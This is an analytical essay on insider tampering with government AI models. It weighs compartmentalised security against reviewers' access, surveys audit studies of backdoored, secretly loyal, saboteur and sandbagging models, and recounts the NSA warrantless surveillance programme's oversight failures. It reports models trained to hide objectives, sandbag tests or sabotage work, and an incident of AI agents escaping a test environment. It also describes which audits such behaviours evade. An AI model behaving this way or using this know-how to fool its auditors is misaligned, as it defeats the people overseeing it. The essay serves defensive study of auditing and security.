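The points above apply to a tamperer whom the programme trusts. But many tamperers would be foreign agents, hackers or disgruntled staff, and the same defences work well against them. Nevo says SL5 should prevent malicious modification and sabotage as well as theft. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call compartments the main structural defence against insiders planted by a foreign state, because an agent in one compartment can't reach the others.

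Suppose an agent gets a job on Dr. Chen's team and wants to alter ALPINE's training code. In the open company, the agent could learn exactly how the code worked and where a change would go unnoticed, and might have permission to edit it. At ISL4, the agent can't even read the code without ALPINE's encryption keys.

The SL5 draft also makes it harder to change the weights directly. The AI chips would run only code with an approved signature, even if a hacker controlled the computer they were attached to. Operations on the weights would need two authorised people. Thiergart and colleagues suggest enforcing this by splitting a cryptographic secret between the two, so that neither half works alone. The US standards they build on advise rotating the pairs, which makes it harder for two people to get to know each other and conspire.

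Data from outside stays in a separate staging area until software has screened it, and people review whatever the software flags. Thiergart and colleagues admit that the best screening available isn't good enough to stop a sophisticated attacker, but a planted document still has to get past these checks.

The framework for protecting insights has its own integrity measures at ISL4. Important software must have reproducible builds, so a second person can rebuild a program from its source code and confirm that it is identical to the version in use. Staff keep critical records on media that nobody can overwrite. These measures would catch someone who secretly changed a program after its review or later tried to remove the evidence.

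The toy model also works in this direction. If each person who can alter the model has a 0.1% chance of being a foreign agent, and 200 people can each alter it alone, there is an 18% chance that at least one agent can tamper. If only five people can, the chance is 0.5%. Requiring two people to act together reduces the chance for the group of 200 to 1.7%, since at least two of them would have to be agents. For the group of five, the same rule reduces it to about one in 100,000. This again assumes independence, and an intelligence service that has placed one agent may deliberately place a second beside them. Even so, these measures reduce the risk far more than colleagues could by watching one another.

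The researchers who worry most about secret loyalties want these protections too, so their work does not support relaxing security. Forethought, whose report did much to publicise the danger of insider tampering, recommends making such loyalties harder to plant by dividing development between teams, having several people review all the code, and strictly controlling who can touch the weights. It also proposes taking a checksum, or fingerprint, of the weights immediately after training, storing it in several safe places and checking it regularly. It wants separate human teams to control the different stages of development even after AI can do all of the work.

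But these measures limit who can change the model, while compartments mostly limit who can see it. The two are easy to confuse because the same locked door often does both. Separation of duties means dividing a sensitive task so that no one can complete it alone. It works only if the second person understands what they are approving. If ALPINE's head needs a signature for his extra line of code and the signer isn't cleared to open the file it loads, she can confirm only that he followed the procedure. ISL4 requires two approvals before anything leaves ALPINE, but both approvers belong to ALPINE.

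In principle, a programme could let five people change the model and 200 people inspect it. On the toy figures, an agent would have a 0.5% chance of being able to make a change, even without the two-person rule, and there would be an 87% chance that somebody would notice a change. The chance of a leak would still be 18%, because everyone who can inspect the model knows something worth stealing. Limiting who can change the model therefore reduces oversight very little, and the two kinds of security conflict almost entirely over who may inspect it.

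### Does it depend on rank?

Roughly speaking, compartments stop a tamperer who ranks below the people controlling them but hide one who controls them. This is one way to reconcile the two cases, though some of the most likely tamperers don't fit the pattern.

A junior member of ALPINE has no say over who joins the compartment, yet it hides his work from Dr. Chen's team just as well as it hides his boss's. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues are right that a planted agent reaches only one compartment, which seriously limits what the agent can steal. It limits tampering less, because a few hundred examples in the right place may be enough to plant hidden behaviour, and that place may be inside the agent's compartment. The check on the junior employee is a colleague inside ALPINE who reads his code before it runs.

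Even a low-ranking system administrator may control the keys, the access lists and the logs. The separate keys at ISL4 prevent one corrupt administrator from opening every compartment, but that administrator could still do a lot of damage inside a single compartment.

A minister, by contrast, has plenty of authority but can't write training code and wouldn't know where to put it. She has to give orders, perhaps to one person who writes the examples, another who adds them to the training run, two who approve the run and one who adjusts the tests. If each of those five has a 10% chance of refusing and reporting her, the chance that at least one will is 41%. A two-person rule helps even against someone at the top, because it forces her to recruit more accomplices. This protection fails if she can waive the rule, choose five people who won't object, or give all five jobs to AI systems.

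An insider's ability to hide tampering depends on whether they control the lists, the exceptions and the records, and on how many other people the job requires. Rank is a fair guide to whether someone has that control, but a poor guide to how much help they need. Compartments are most dangerous when the person who controls them needs nobody's help, and automated research makes that more likely.

### Do the SL5 rules bind the people in charge?

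The SL5 draft names integrity as one of its aims and lists insiders among the threats. Some of its rules would hinder a director who wanted to tamper with a model. Anyone without the highest level of vetting needs a constant escort inside the secure rooms, and staff must log what the visitor does. Two people must authorise an operation on the weights, and at least one of them must be a custodian with that level of vetting, so a director couldn't load a different model alone.

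The organisation, however, decides many of the details. It chooses which actions need two people, though Thiergart and colleagues urge it to concentrate on operations involving the most powerful models and the keys that protect them. Loading new weights would presumably need two people, but editing the example answers used in training might not, and that is where an insider has the greatest advantage. The organisation also decides which models are powerful enough to need SL5 protection. Even the construction rules depend on whether it is worried mainly about theft of the weights or about sabotage as well.

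The signature requirement has a similar limit, because a valid signature proves only that somebody with the right key approved the code. If the director can give orders to the person who holds the key, the altered code will still have a valid signature.

The organisation's own chief security officer or site manager certifies that the facility meets the standard. The draft lists as an open question whether self-certification provides any real assurance compared with a government's approval. A state programme could easily get government approval, but the official who grants it might answer to the same minister as the director, in which case the approval would still amount to self-certification.

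The draft's programme for catching insiders has a similar structure. It reproduces US guidance that puts a senior official in charge, and in government bodies the head of the agency designates that official. The draft also bases how closely the organisation monitors each post on that post's access to important models and critical systems. A director who gives orders but never logs in might therefore get less scrutiny than the engineer who carries them out.

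This is only version 0.1. It concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and specialised chips, and says that SL5 will require many other controls. It may omit the case of a corrupt director only because that subject can wait, since a programme can rewrite its rules of authority much faster than it can build a shielded data centre.

Forethought sets a stricter test by requiring security to hold against even the most senior insiders. It accepts that a determined leader could remove many of the protections. But it hopes that removing them would be difficult once they were in place, and that many people who might abuse an AI system are opportunists who would act only if nothing stopped them. Some protections would also be outside the leader's control. For example, a government can't rewrite a supplier's terms of service by itself, although this doesn't help when the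 government owns the model.

Forethought therefore wants legislative committees and courts to oversee a centralised project, and a structure in which no single official can decide too much alone. For the two-person rule, this would mean giving one of the two keys to somebody the director can't dismiss.

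## What can reviewers find when their access is limited?

FrontierOrg's tester at ISL5 can question the model as much as she likes, but it will keep passing her tests because she has no reason to type the phrase that ALPINE's head chose. She might do better with access to the weights, training data or training code. Researchers have tried to measure how much this access helps, mostly by planting hidden behaviour in a model and asking auditors to find it without telling them what it is.

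Auditors call her position black-box access because she can query the model but not look inside it. With white-box access, she could examine its weights and internal workings, and train it further. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) adds "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results.

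The paper argues that auditors need to do more than question a model. A model accepts far more inputs than anyone can try, so auditors test those that seem relevant, and anyone planting a backdoor will pick a trigger outside that range. A developer who knows the tests can also adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

The time needed to try every possible trigger phrase grows rapidly with the phrase's length. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a small model may use about 50,000 different ones. At 1,000 inputs a second, a tester would need about a month to try every two-token phrase and about 4,000 years to try every three-token phrase. She would also have to follow each phrase with a question that brought out the hidden behaviour.

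*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should have at least black-box access, because questioning the system shows how it actually behaves and carries fewer risks than deeper access. The lower risk fits a secret programme's priorities, so it matters how much reviewers can find with black-box access alone.

### Four teams and a hidden objective

In 2025 Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and conceal it, then challenged four teams to identify the objective. It was a form of reward hacking, which means scoring well in training in ways the developer didn't intend. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) says the team that failed could only query the model, and contrasts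 it with a team that succeeded using the weights and training data.

Lamerton and Roger (2026) recount in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* that asking the model about its objective never worked under realistic conditions. Marks and colleagues had trained it not to reveal it. A sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into recognisable concepts, did work. The team limited to queries could not analyse the model's internal activity or search its training data, so it had to guess the objective before it could test for it.

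One failure is weak evidence, since that team may have been less skilled or less lucky. Anthropic later gave the same puzzle to AI agents, which researchers can run from scratch as many times as they like. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single agent with a full set of tools solved it 13% of the time, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Interpretability tools (tools for examining a model's internal activity) and a search of the training data were key to solving it. However, Anthropic had developed the agents on the same puzzle, so the success rates may be inflated.

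In one published run, an agent examined the model's internal activity and began to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often. It confirmed this by asking the model some questions. The questions were easy once the agent had the idea, but it got the idea from the internal activity.

### A model loyal to one politician

Lamerton and Roger tested something closer to what a government fears. Their three models, with 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 32 billion weights, were each secretly loyal to one politician. The models acted as ordinary assistants unless a user showed extreme views that could benefit the politician. They then encouraged the user to act on those views. The loyalty appeared about 70% of the time in conversations written to bring it out.

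The researchers then questioned the models at five levels of prior knowledge. At level 1, the auditor knew only that models can have hidden objectives. At level 2, the auditor also knew that a model might be secretly loyal to someone. At level 3, the auditor also knew the situation that activated the loyalty. At level 4, the auditor knew the politician's name instead of the situation, and at level 5, the auditor knew both.

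At levels 1 to 3, no questioning technique detected the loyalty in any of the models. The auditors collected 1,350 answers across the three model sizes, but they repeated a limited set of prompts, so these weren't 1,350 independent attempts. Knowing the name helped a little. The detection rates at level 4, each based on 30 answers, were as follows.

| Technique | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 32 billion |
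|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model directly | 10% | 17% | 10% |
| Writing the start of its answer | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Writing the start of its private reasoning | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Having it continue plain text, outside the chat format | 3% | 0% | 13% |
| Letting it write the user's messages too | 10% | 0% | 7% |

The highest rate, 17%, is five answers out of 30, so the differences between techniques and sizes may be due to chance. Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, an automated auditor that holds whole conversations with a model. Up to level 4, its scores for the loyal models were close to those for models with no loyalty.

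At level 5, the auditors already knew everything and only had to confirm it. In Petri's conversations, the loyal behaviour appeared 40% to 50% of the time, depending on the model's size. But the smallest model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of conversations even before it was made loyal, because a weak model may go along with an extreme act when asked about it. A tester who saw such an answer would need to know whether the model treats other politicians the same way. When Lamerton and Roger asked the 7-billion-parameter model the same questions about four other politicians, it gave loyal answers 4% to 8% of the time, compared with 18% for the politician it was loyal to.

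A tester without hints could in principle repeat this comparison for every plausible combination of politician and situation. Testing 100 politicians in 100 situations, with 20 conversations for each pair, would take 200,000 conversations. Lamerton and Roger consider a brute-force search prohibitively expensive, though a government that seriously suspected its own model could probably afford a search of this size. Writing a list that includes the right situation may be harder, especially if that situation arises only in classified work the tester has never seen.

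The name was the only hint that helped on its own. A colleague who had heard which official was taking an unusual interest in the model could therefore be very useful to the tester, but compartmentalization discourages the two from talking.

### Reading the training data

Lamerton and Roger had more success with the training data. They mixed the poisoned conversations, which taught the loyalty, into ordinary ones in three different proportions. They then took 100 conversations at random from each mixture and asked another AI model to rate how concerning each one was, from 1 to 5. Precision is the share of the conversations rated most concerning that were poisoned.

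| Poisoned share of the data | Expected in a sample of 100 | Rated 5 | Of these, poisoned | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 12 or 13 | 7 | 5 | 71% |
| 6.25% | About 6 | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| 3.125% | About 3 | 3 | 1 | 33% |

The numbers are tiny, but precision apparently fell because there were two false alarms in every sample while the number of poisoned conversations kept shrinking. The check seems to have caught between a third and a half of the poisoned conversations each time, so it may not have got any worse at recognising them. Lamerton and Roger point out that even one flagged conversation is enough to start an investigation.

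Suppose ALPINE's head hides 300 poisoned example answers among 300,000. If the check still caught 40% of them and wrongly flagged 2% of the rest, it would flag about 120 poisoned examples and 6,000 harmless ones, so only about one flag in 50 would be correct. At a minute each, a reviewer would need about 100 hours to read all the flagged examples, which is tedious but feasible.

Lamerton and Roger's poisoned conversations encouraged violence and sabotage, so they were easier to recognise than ALPINE's would be. An answer that plays down a complaint about a minister might just look polite. A reviewer would be more likely to notice that 300 answers shared an odd phrase and the same slant, but would need to see the whole collection to do so. Lamerton and Roger also warn that a more sophisticated attacker could prepare data that passes this kind of check.

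For that reason, Banerjee and Aarne pair filters with auditable records of what data the developer used and where it came from. Such records could expose ALPINE's extra file even if every answer in it looked innocent, because no team outside ALPINE would have supplied the file.

### When questioning works

Some audits have been much more successful. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work, for instance by deleting data. They mixed these with two harmless versions and had Anthropic's automated auditor produce about 2,100 test conversations. Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, then correctly identified which of the five models were saboteurs within two hours.

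The automated auditor's summary and scores pointed to only one of the three saboteurs. It had recorded clear sabotage by the other two, but that evidence disappeared when it averaged over so many conversations. Bowman found the evidence by reading the most suspicious conversations himself.

This case was easy in one respect, because the researchers hadn't trained the saboteurs to hide. The auditors also knew the models' working environment very well. The saboteurs misbehaved mainly in the kind of work Anthropic itself does, and Treutlein and colleagues conclude that the saboteurs would be hard to tell from harmless models without test material from the relevant settings. Someone testing a model used for intelligence work would similarly need realistic examples of what analysts ask it.

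Sheshadri and colleagues ran a broader comparison. They built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, including a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained the models not to confess. An AI agent then investigated each model with different tools and made ten guesses, succeeding if any was right.

With ordinary chat, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. This rose to 58% with the best tool, which used a second AI model to write many varied openings for the target to continue as plain text. White-box tools helped less. They raised the success rate from about 40% to 47% on the models that were easiest to audit, but slightly lowered it on those with the stronger training against confession. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent often followed false leads or didn't recognise the significance of relevant clues it had seen.

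One behaviour in the collection resembles a loyalty. The model gave researchers from Anthropic nothing but praise, while treating everyone else normally. No white-box tool helped the agent find this. But when the agent made the model write the user's side of the conversation, the model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. Using this method, the agent found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts, depending on how the researchers had instilled it.

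Lamerton and Roger found nothing with the same technique until they knew the politician's name. They used ten handwritten prompts, whereas Sheshadri and colleagues generated many prompts automatically and let the agent follow up on the answers. The loyal models may also have been harder to investigate. Nobody has run both sets of methods on both sets of models, so it isn't clear which explanation matters more.

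These results count against the idea that deeper access always finds more, but they don't show that a terminal is enough. The best techniques make the model continue raw text or write the user's messages, and an ordinary chat window doesn't allow either. Sheshadri and colleagues also didn't let their agent search the training data, which had been very helpful to Anthropic's earlier agents.

### Looking inside the model

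In January 2024, Hubinger and colleagues published the "sleeper agents" experiment, in which they planted backdoors in language models and found that the backdoors survived safety training. Training the models on inputs designed to provoke bad behaviour could even hide a backdoor, so a model might behave better in tests while the backdoor remained.

Later work on the same kind of model was more encouraging. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reviews experiments with linear probes, which are simple statistical classifiers that read a model's internal activity. The probes detected when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave, scoring above 99% on a scale where guessing scores 50%. They worked even when their builders did not know the trigger. Other researchers developed specialised training that removed backdoors more successfully than ordinary safety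 training did.

A probe of this kind detects misbehaviour as it begins, so it doesn't reveal the trigger in advance. Someone with access to the model's internal activity on classified questions has to keep the probe running while analysts use the model. Lamerton and Roger suggest trying probes on models with secret loyalties, but their own study tested the models only with black-box methods.

Other tools look for the trigger before anyone uses the model. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner for models whose weights are available. The scanner looks for text that draws an abnormal amount of the model's attention, as triggers tend to do. It found 36 of 41 backdoors in models trained to give one fixed response to a trigger, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The largest model tested had 14 billion weights, and *Compositional Threat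 Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cautions that the scanner can't certify a large frontier model.

Thirteen clean models are also too few to establish how often the scanner raises false alarms. The true rate could be as high as 20%. If it were 5%, and one government model in 100 had a backdoor, only about 15% of the scanner's alarms would be genuine. An alarm would still be a good reason to investigate further, but someone would need permission to do so.

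Sometimes a method gives a reviewer only a clue. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a sleeper agent whose trigger was a marker containing the word "deployment". The method produced phrases such as "you are now deployed". None of these set off the backdoor, but a person reading them might well guess what to try next.

### Comparing two versions

In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) recovered parts of triggers without running the suspect model. The method subtracts the weights of a trusted earlier version of the model from the suspect model's weights, which leaves only what the later training changed. It then measures how strongly this change responds to each token in the model's vocabulary.

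That ranking is almost useless by itself because harmless training tends to affect many of the same tokens. Khilar therefore compares each token's score with its usual score in several clean models trained from the same starting point. A token that stands out only in the suspect model is probably part of a trigger. When the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens.

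The method named a correct token in all 14 ordinary backdoors that Khilar counted, but the models were very small, and attackers who knew about the method could defeat it. Khilar built one such attack without making the backdoor any less effective. According to Khilar, the US government's TrojAI research programme also found that weight analysis works best on small models with reference copies for comparison, and much worse on large, complex ones.

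Cryptographers have also proved that, for some kinds of network, someone who constructs the weights directly can plant a backdoor that no efficient examination will find. Khilar notes that these proofs don't cover an attacker who has to install the behaviour by training on poisoned data, which is what ALPINE's head does.

For a secret programme, the important requirement is the trusted earlier version. If the engineer who discovered the overnight retraining could have compared the weights from before and after, she could have examined the change itself instead of guessing which questions might reveal it. The change might still have had an innocent explanation.

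### Is this really the model's answer?

A tester at a terminal also has to trust that the answers on her screen are the model's real answers to her questions. Goyal and colleagues studied a developer who cheats by reporting the model's response to a different input. They trained automated auditors on 1,500 small classifiers, varying the auditors' access, data and computing power. Access to the models' internal activity was decisive for catching the substitution, and activity in the layers closest to the input helped the most.

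The pattern was different for other tasks. When the auditors estimated whether a model treated two groups equally, asking more questions and using more computing power helped more than deeper access. When they tested four large language models for lying, some access to the models' internal activity was valuable, but deeper access added little. Deeper access didn't always help with kinds of lie the auditors hadn't trained on.

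An agency checking for ordinary bias may get most of what it needs from a good black-box audit. It has a much stronger reason to want access to the model's internals if it suspects that an insider is deceiving its reviewers.

### When someone prepares the model for the test

Testers can also go wrong when a model's makers try to fool them. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) had one team prepare five models, some of which sandbagged, meaning they hid part of their ability during tests. A second team had to identify the sandbagging models. The contest involved researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the non-profit FAR.AI and Anthropic.

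After 160 hours of work with questions, transcripts and probes, the second team had judged only one of the five models correctly. They accused all three honest models of sandbagging. One of the models that was sandbagging had learned to imitate a weaker model so well that nothing in its answers looked wrong. The team's report called it "the only model that should be deployed", according to *Auditing games for sandbagging paper*, a summary of the contest.

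The probes correctly flagged one sandbagging model. But the first team had also taught some models harmless quirks, such as overusing double negatives, and these set off the probes too, so the auditors couldn't tell which warnings to believe.

In a second round, the auditors could also train the models. Training a sandbagging model on one correct answer to a test question restored its full ability, and this exposed a model they had missed in the first round. They still judged only two of the five models correctly, partly because the extra training also improved some honest models. Training on tasks where a model wasn't sandbagging didn't help.

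Retraining might therefore be a useful precaution if testers know which task a tamperer would want the model to fail. It would help less against a loyalty that appears in an unknown situation, because the testers wouldn't know what to train on.

### Code and history

There is much less experimental evidence about how training code and development records help reviewers, because the contests above concentrated on the finished model and sometimes its data. Casper and colleagues argue, plausibly, that such material lets auditors trace a problem to the data or decision that caused it, and helps them choose tests that the developer hasn't already run.

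Records could deserve more attention than researchers give them. A reviewer who found ALPINE's unlisted file could ask who added it and why, without having to judge whether its contents were suspicious or discover the phrase that activates the behaviour.

An insider who controls the log could remove the file from it, but would find it harder to make a false history match other people's copies of the data, code and weights.

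### Would the results hold in a secret programme?

Most of these models are much smaller than the ones governments now use. Khilar's had well under a billion weights, and Lamerton and Roger's largest had 32 billion. Treutlein and colleagues used a version of a leading commercial model from 2025, but their saboteurs did not try to hide.

Real tampering could be easier or harder to find than the behaviours planted in these studies. Sheshadri and colleagues note that a narrow round of extra training leaves recognisable traces, so behaviours planted this way may be easier to find than ones spread more widely through a model. A well-funded insider could also test a hidden behaviour against published auditing methods, as Khilar did, and keep improving it until the methods failed. But a government could spend far more on an audit than these researchers did. The agent in *AuditBench* ran on Claude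 Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and today's stronger models may be better at interpreting the clues it missed.

The auditors in these contests also expected to find something. A tester in a real programme examines models that have almost never been tampered with, and she has a deadline and a supervisor who wants the model approved. None of the experiments took place in a classified programme or gave the tamperer power over the auditors' careers. The laboratory detection rates, though low, may therefore overstate how often a real tester would catch tampering, even if better tools would raise them.

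### What the locks leave for a reviewer

Even companies without classified work let outside reviewers do little more than ask questions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes outside access to model internals, source code and training data as highly limited. Goyal and colleagues describe a recent case in which OpenAI's autonomous agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers carried out the only external investigation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices, worked from seven questions agreed in advance, and couldn't query the main model involved. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report.

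In a facility built to the SL5 draft, reviewers would face technical limits as well as reluctance. Llama 3.3 70B, the base model for Sheshadri and colleagues' main experiments, has 80 layers, each of which produces 8,192 numbers for every token. At two bytes per number, that is about 1.3 megabytes per token. If data could leave the weight enclave at only ten kilobytes a second, a reviewer outside would wait more than two minutes for the internal activity for a single token.

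A reviewer could run her analysis inside the enclave and take out only the conclusion, as several proposals for secure inspection suggest. But the enclave's ban on trying out new code would make this difficult. Sheshadri and colleagues had to revise their white-box tools repeatedly before they got useful results. If the reviewer needed a new signature for each revision, she might run out of time or have to explain every suspicion to the people she was investigating.

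The same conflict affects the organisation's own auditors. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) notes that internal auditors normally expect unrestricted access to what they need, but that giving more people access to model weights and training systems creates security risks. A reviewer with both versions of the weights, the training data and the code would have the best chance of finding ALPINE's change, but she would also have everything a foreign intelligence service wants.

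Anti-theft rules let a reviewer query the model from a terminal because a few sentences of output reveal much less than the weights do. The most promising check on the training data requires no new science and only about 100 hours of reading, but the reader must be cleared to see all of the data, and ISL5 may leave nobody with that clearance.

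## What have past secret programmes hidden from their own staff and overseers?

The US Justice Department also had too few cleared reviewers after the attacks of September 11, 2001. For 19 months, only one lawyer in the office that issues the department's formal legal opinions had access to a new surveillance programme, and he wrote the opinions declaring it lawful. Other lawyers found serious mistakes in his work within months of gaining access to the programme.

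No public record shows a government planting a secret loyalty in its own AI model, so the closest precedents come from surveillance, cryptography and nuclear weapons. The surveillance programme did not involve tampering with a product, but it has the most detailed public record of who could see what, and when.

### One lawyer and a closed list

On October 4, 2001, President George W. Bush secretly authorised the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, to collect some international calls and emails inside the United States without a court order. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978 normally required one from a special court. The NSA could also collect metadata, the records of who contacted whom. Bush kept renewing the authorisation, usually for 30 to 60 days at a time, until early 2007.

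Most of what the public knows comes from the *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009), by the inspectors general, or internal watchdogs, of the Justice and Defense departments, the CIA, the NSA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. They also wrote a fuller report, which stayed entirely classified until 2015. The government then released parts of it after declassification requests from the Justice Department's inspector general and freedom-of-information requests from the New York Times and others (DOJ Office of the Inspector General, 2019).

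The NSA's director, Michael Hayden, could brief the staff who ran the programme on his own authority, but he needed the White House's approval to brief members of Congress, judges of the surveillance court or his own inspector general. Alberto Gonzales, then the White House counsel, told investigators that Bush personally decided every request to brief someone who wasn't running operations.

| Person or group | When they gained access |
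|---|---|
| Attorney General John Ashcroft | October 4, 2001, the day he certified the programme as legal |
| NSA general counsel | October 4, 2001 |
| Four leaders of the congressional intelligence committees | October 25, 2001 |
| Presiding judge of the surveillance court | January 31, 2002 |
| NSA inspector general | August 2002 |
| Jack Goldsmith, new head of the Justice Department's legal opinions office | November 17, 2003 |
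| Terrorism prosecutors | Mid-2004 |
| The surveillance court's other judges | January 2006 |
| Larry Thompson, deputy attorney general until August 2003 | Never |

The list was much less restrictive for people who did the work. About 90 NSA employees gained access within a week, according to a working draft by the NSA Office of the Inspector General (2009). By June 2002, two months before the inspector general gained access, the total was above 500, according to a passage from the leaked draft quoted by the digital-rights group EFF.

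The vice president's counsel, David Addington, drafted the first authorisation. Hayden advised him on the technology, but said nobody else from the NSA, including its general counsel, took part. Hayden saw no Justice Department lawyers at the meetings he attended.

John Yoo, a deputy in the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, did the legal analysis. His first opinion directly addressing the programme came four weeks after it began. The office normally has other lawyers check every opinion, but Yoo noted in this one that it had not gone through that review because the subject was sensitive and time was short. His supervisor, Jay Bybee, never got access to the programme and learned of Yoo's role from the press.

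Yoo argued that Congress had not clearly tried to restrict the president's power to order such surveillance for national security. But FISA allows surveillance without a court order for 15 days after Congress declares war, which suggests that Congress had considered wartime and set a limit. Yoo mentioned neither this provision nor *Youngstown*, a leading 1952 Supreme Court case on the president's wartime powers. He also described some of the NSA's activities inaccurately.

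FISA is a public law, so any lawyer could look up its 15-day section. But a classified opinion left that section out, and almost nobody who would have recognised the omission was allowed to read the opinion.

### Working without the whole picture

Hayden briefed the first group of NSA staff on October 8. He told them that the authorisation came from the president and that the general counsel considered it legal, but he did not share its specific contents. The general counsel had reached his view in a day, and his office did not formally record its reasoning.

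When the general counsel later asked to read the Justice Department's opinion, he was turned down too, though Addington read him a few paragraphs over a secure telephone line, according to notes on the leaked draft in emptywheel's *Working Thread NSA IG Report* (2013). The Inspectors General of the DoD, CIA, NSA and ODNI (2009) found, in annexes to the fuller report, that the CIA's lawyers also had very limited access to these opinions.

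Hayden took reassurance from the attorney general's signature, and the attorney general relied on Yoo. Hundreds of people knew about the programme, but they depended heavily on Yoo's judgement that it was legal, like the 200 people in the earlier calculation who all rely on a single log.

Some people contributed without knowing that the programme existed. Each renewal needed an assessment of the terrorist threat, and the CIA analysts who wrote the early ones did not know what they were for. The CIA director's chief of staff then added a closing paragraph recommending that the president authorise the surveillance. A senior White House official had originally supplied that paragraph. Later authors knew the purpose and called the assessments "scary memos". They understood that if they described a threat, the programme would probably be renewed again.

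James Baker ran the Justice Department office that applied to the surveillance court for orders. The White House hadn't included him in the programme, and he gained access only after he came upon "strange, unattributed" language that led him to it. The court's presiding judge wanted the department to identify, and later to remove, anything in an application that came from the programme. Nobody else in Baker's office had access until March 2004, so he had to ask lawyers to change their applications without telling them why.

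Baker told his lawyers that they didn't have to sign anything they were uncomfortable with, and he had to reassign some cases as a result. His reason was honest, since he was trying to avoid misleading the court. But his lawyers couldn't check it, just as the engineer couldn't check what her supervisor told her about the overnight retraining.

The secrecy also contributed to violations of the president's order. The NSA Office of the Inspector General found that the first two violations happened partly because few, if any, operational staff could see the authorisation's terms. Its investigators considered it unreasonable to hold people accountable for breaking an order they hadn't seen. They recommended that Hayden give staff written instructions, and he issued the first in March 2003, 17 months after the programme began.

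### An inspector who couldn't see the legal opinions

The NSA's inspector general waited ten months for access, and the people involved gave different explanations. The general counsel said the president wouldn't allow it sooner. Hayden thought it would have been inappropriate to involve an inspector before operations had settled down, and he recalled having to "make a case" to the White House. In a passage that emptywheel quotes, the inspector general pointed out that he had taken the job only in April 2002, so part of the delay may have had an innocent cause.

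His office was useful once it was admitted to the programme. It carried out three investigations and ten reviews of the programme's controls, and one investigation led directly to the programme's manager being replaced. In 2005 the office compared the approved phone numbers and email addresses with those the NSA was actually monitoring. Some were still being monitored after staff should have removed them, and others were being monitored because of typing errors, but the office found no intentional misuse.

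These reviews could establish whether the staff had followed the president's authorisation, but not whether the authorisation was lawful. In December 2003 the inspector general asked Addington for the legal opinions and was told that the request had to come from Hayden. An AI reviewer would be in a similar position if she could confirm that the deployed model matched the approved one, but couldn't examine how the approved one was made.

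The surveillance court was given even less information. Ashcroft briefed its presiding judge, Royce Lamberth, but emphasised that he wasn't asking the court to approve the programme. When Lamberth's successor, Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, asked about the president's authority, the Justice Department showed her a letter from Yoo, which she had to read at the White House and couldn't keep. She later said the letter gave a broad overview of the law but didn't analyse the programme's specifics. She also asked the government to tell more judges about the programme, but it refused.

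Hayden and his successor gave about 49 briefings to members of Congress and their staff, 17 of them before newspapers revealed the programme in December 2005. Hayden said nobody at these briefings suggested stopping it. This is weak evidence that Congress was satisfied, because the members heard mainly from the people running the programme. In March 2004 the White House called an emergency meeting to tell eight congressional leaders that the Justice Department objected to parts of the programme, but invited nobody from the department. Gonzales later testified that the leaders had agreed the programme should continue, but three of them publicly disputed this.

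### The second reader

Yoo left in May 2003, and the White House chose Patrick Philbin to replace him as the attorney general's adviser on the programme. Philbin noticed the missing 15-day section. By August he had told Ashcroft that the legal analysis had problems, though he thought its conclusions were probably right.

Philbin then pushed for access for Goldsmith, who had become head of the opinions office in October. Addington told Philbin he would have to justify the request before it went to the president. Goldsmith gained access in November and shared Philbin's concerns. In December he asked the White House to admit James Comey, the new deputy attorney general. According to Goldsmith's notes, Addington and Gonzales "bristled". They gave way in late January 2004, and Comey agreed that the concerns were justified.

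By early March, the three lawyers had concluded that Yoo's opinions didn't cover everything the NSA was doing. Ashcroft agreed with them at lunch on March 4 and went into hospital later that day with acute pancreatitis. Comey took over his powers and refused to recertify the programme unless the White House changed it. On the evening of March 10, Gonzales and the president's chief of staff took the renewal to Ashcroft's hospital room. Ashcroft repeated the legal objections, said he was no longer the attorney general and pointed to Comey.

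Bush renewed the programme the next morning with Gonzales's certification in place of the Justice Department's. Comey, Goldsmith and FBI director Robert Mueller drafted resignation letters. Comey met Bush on March 12 and got the impression that nobody had fully informed the president of the department's objections, although the White House staff had known of them for weeks. On March 17, Bush agreed to modify some activities and stop others that the department considered legally unsupported.

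Ashcroft had been misinformed too. In a memorandum that May, he wrote that he had been certifying the programme under a "misimpression" of some of the NSA's activities. He had approved it for more than two years and understood the problem only when Philbin and Goldsmith explained it to him.

This episode suggests that a few well-placed reviewers with full access can achieve more than hundreds of people with partial access. The White House itself had chosen Philbin, and he still found the problem within about three months. But he saw Yoo's work only because Yoo had changed jobs. The reviewers also needed influence. The White House wanted the department's signature because it reassured the NSA and the private companies that helped with the collection, but Bush went ahead without it until senior officials prepared to resign.

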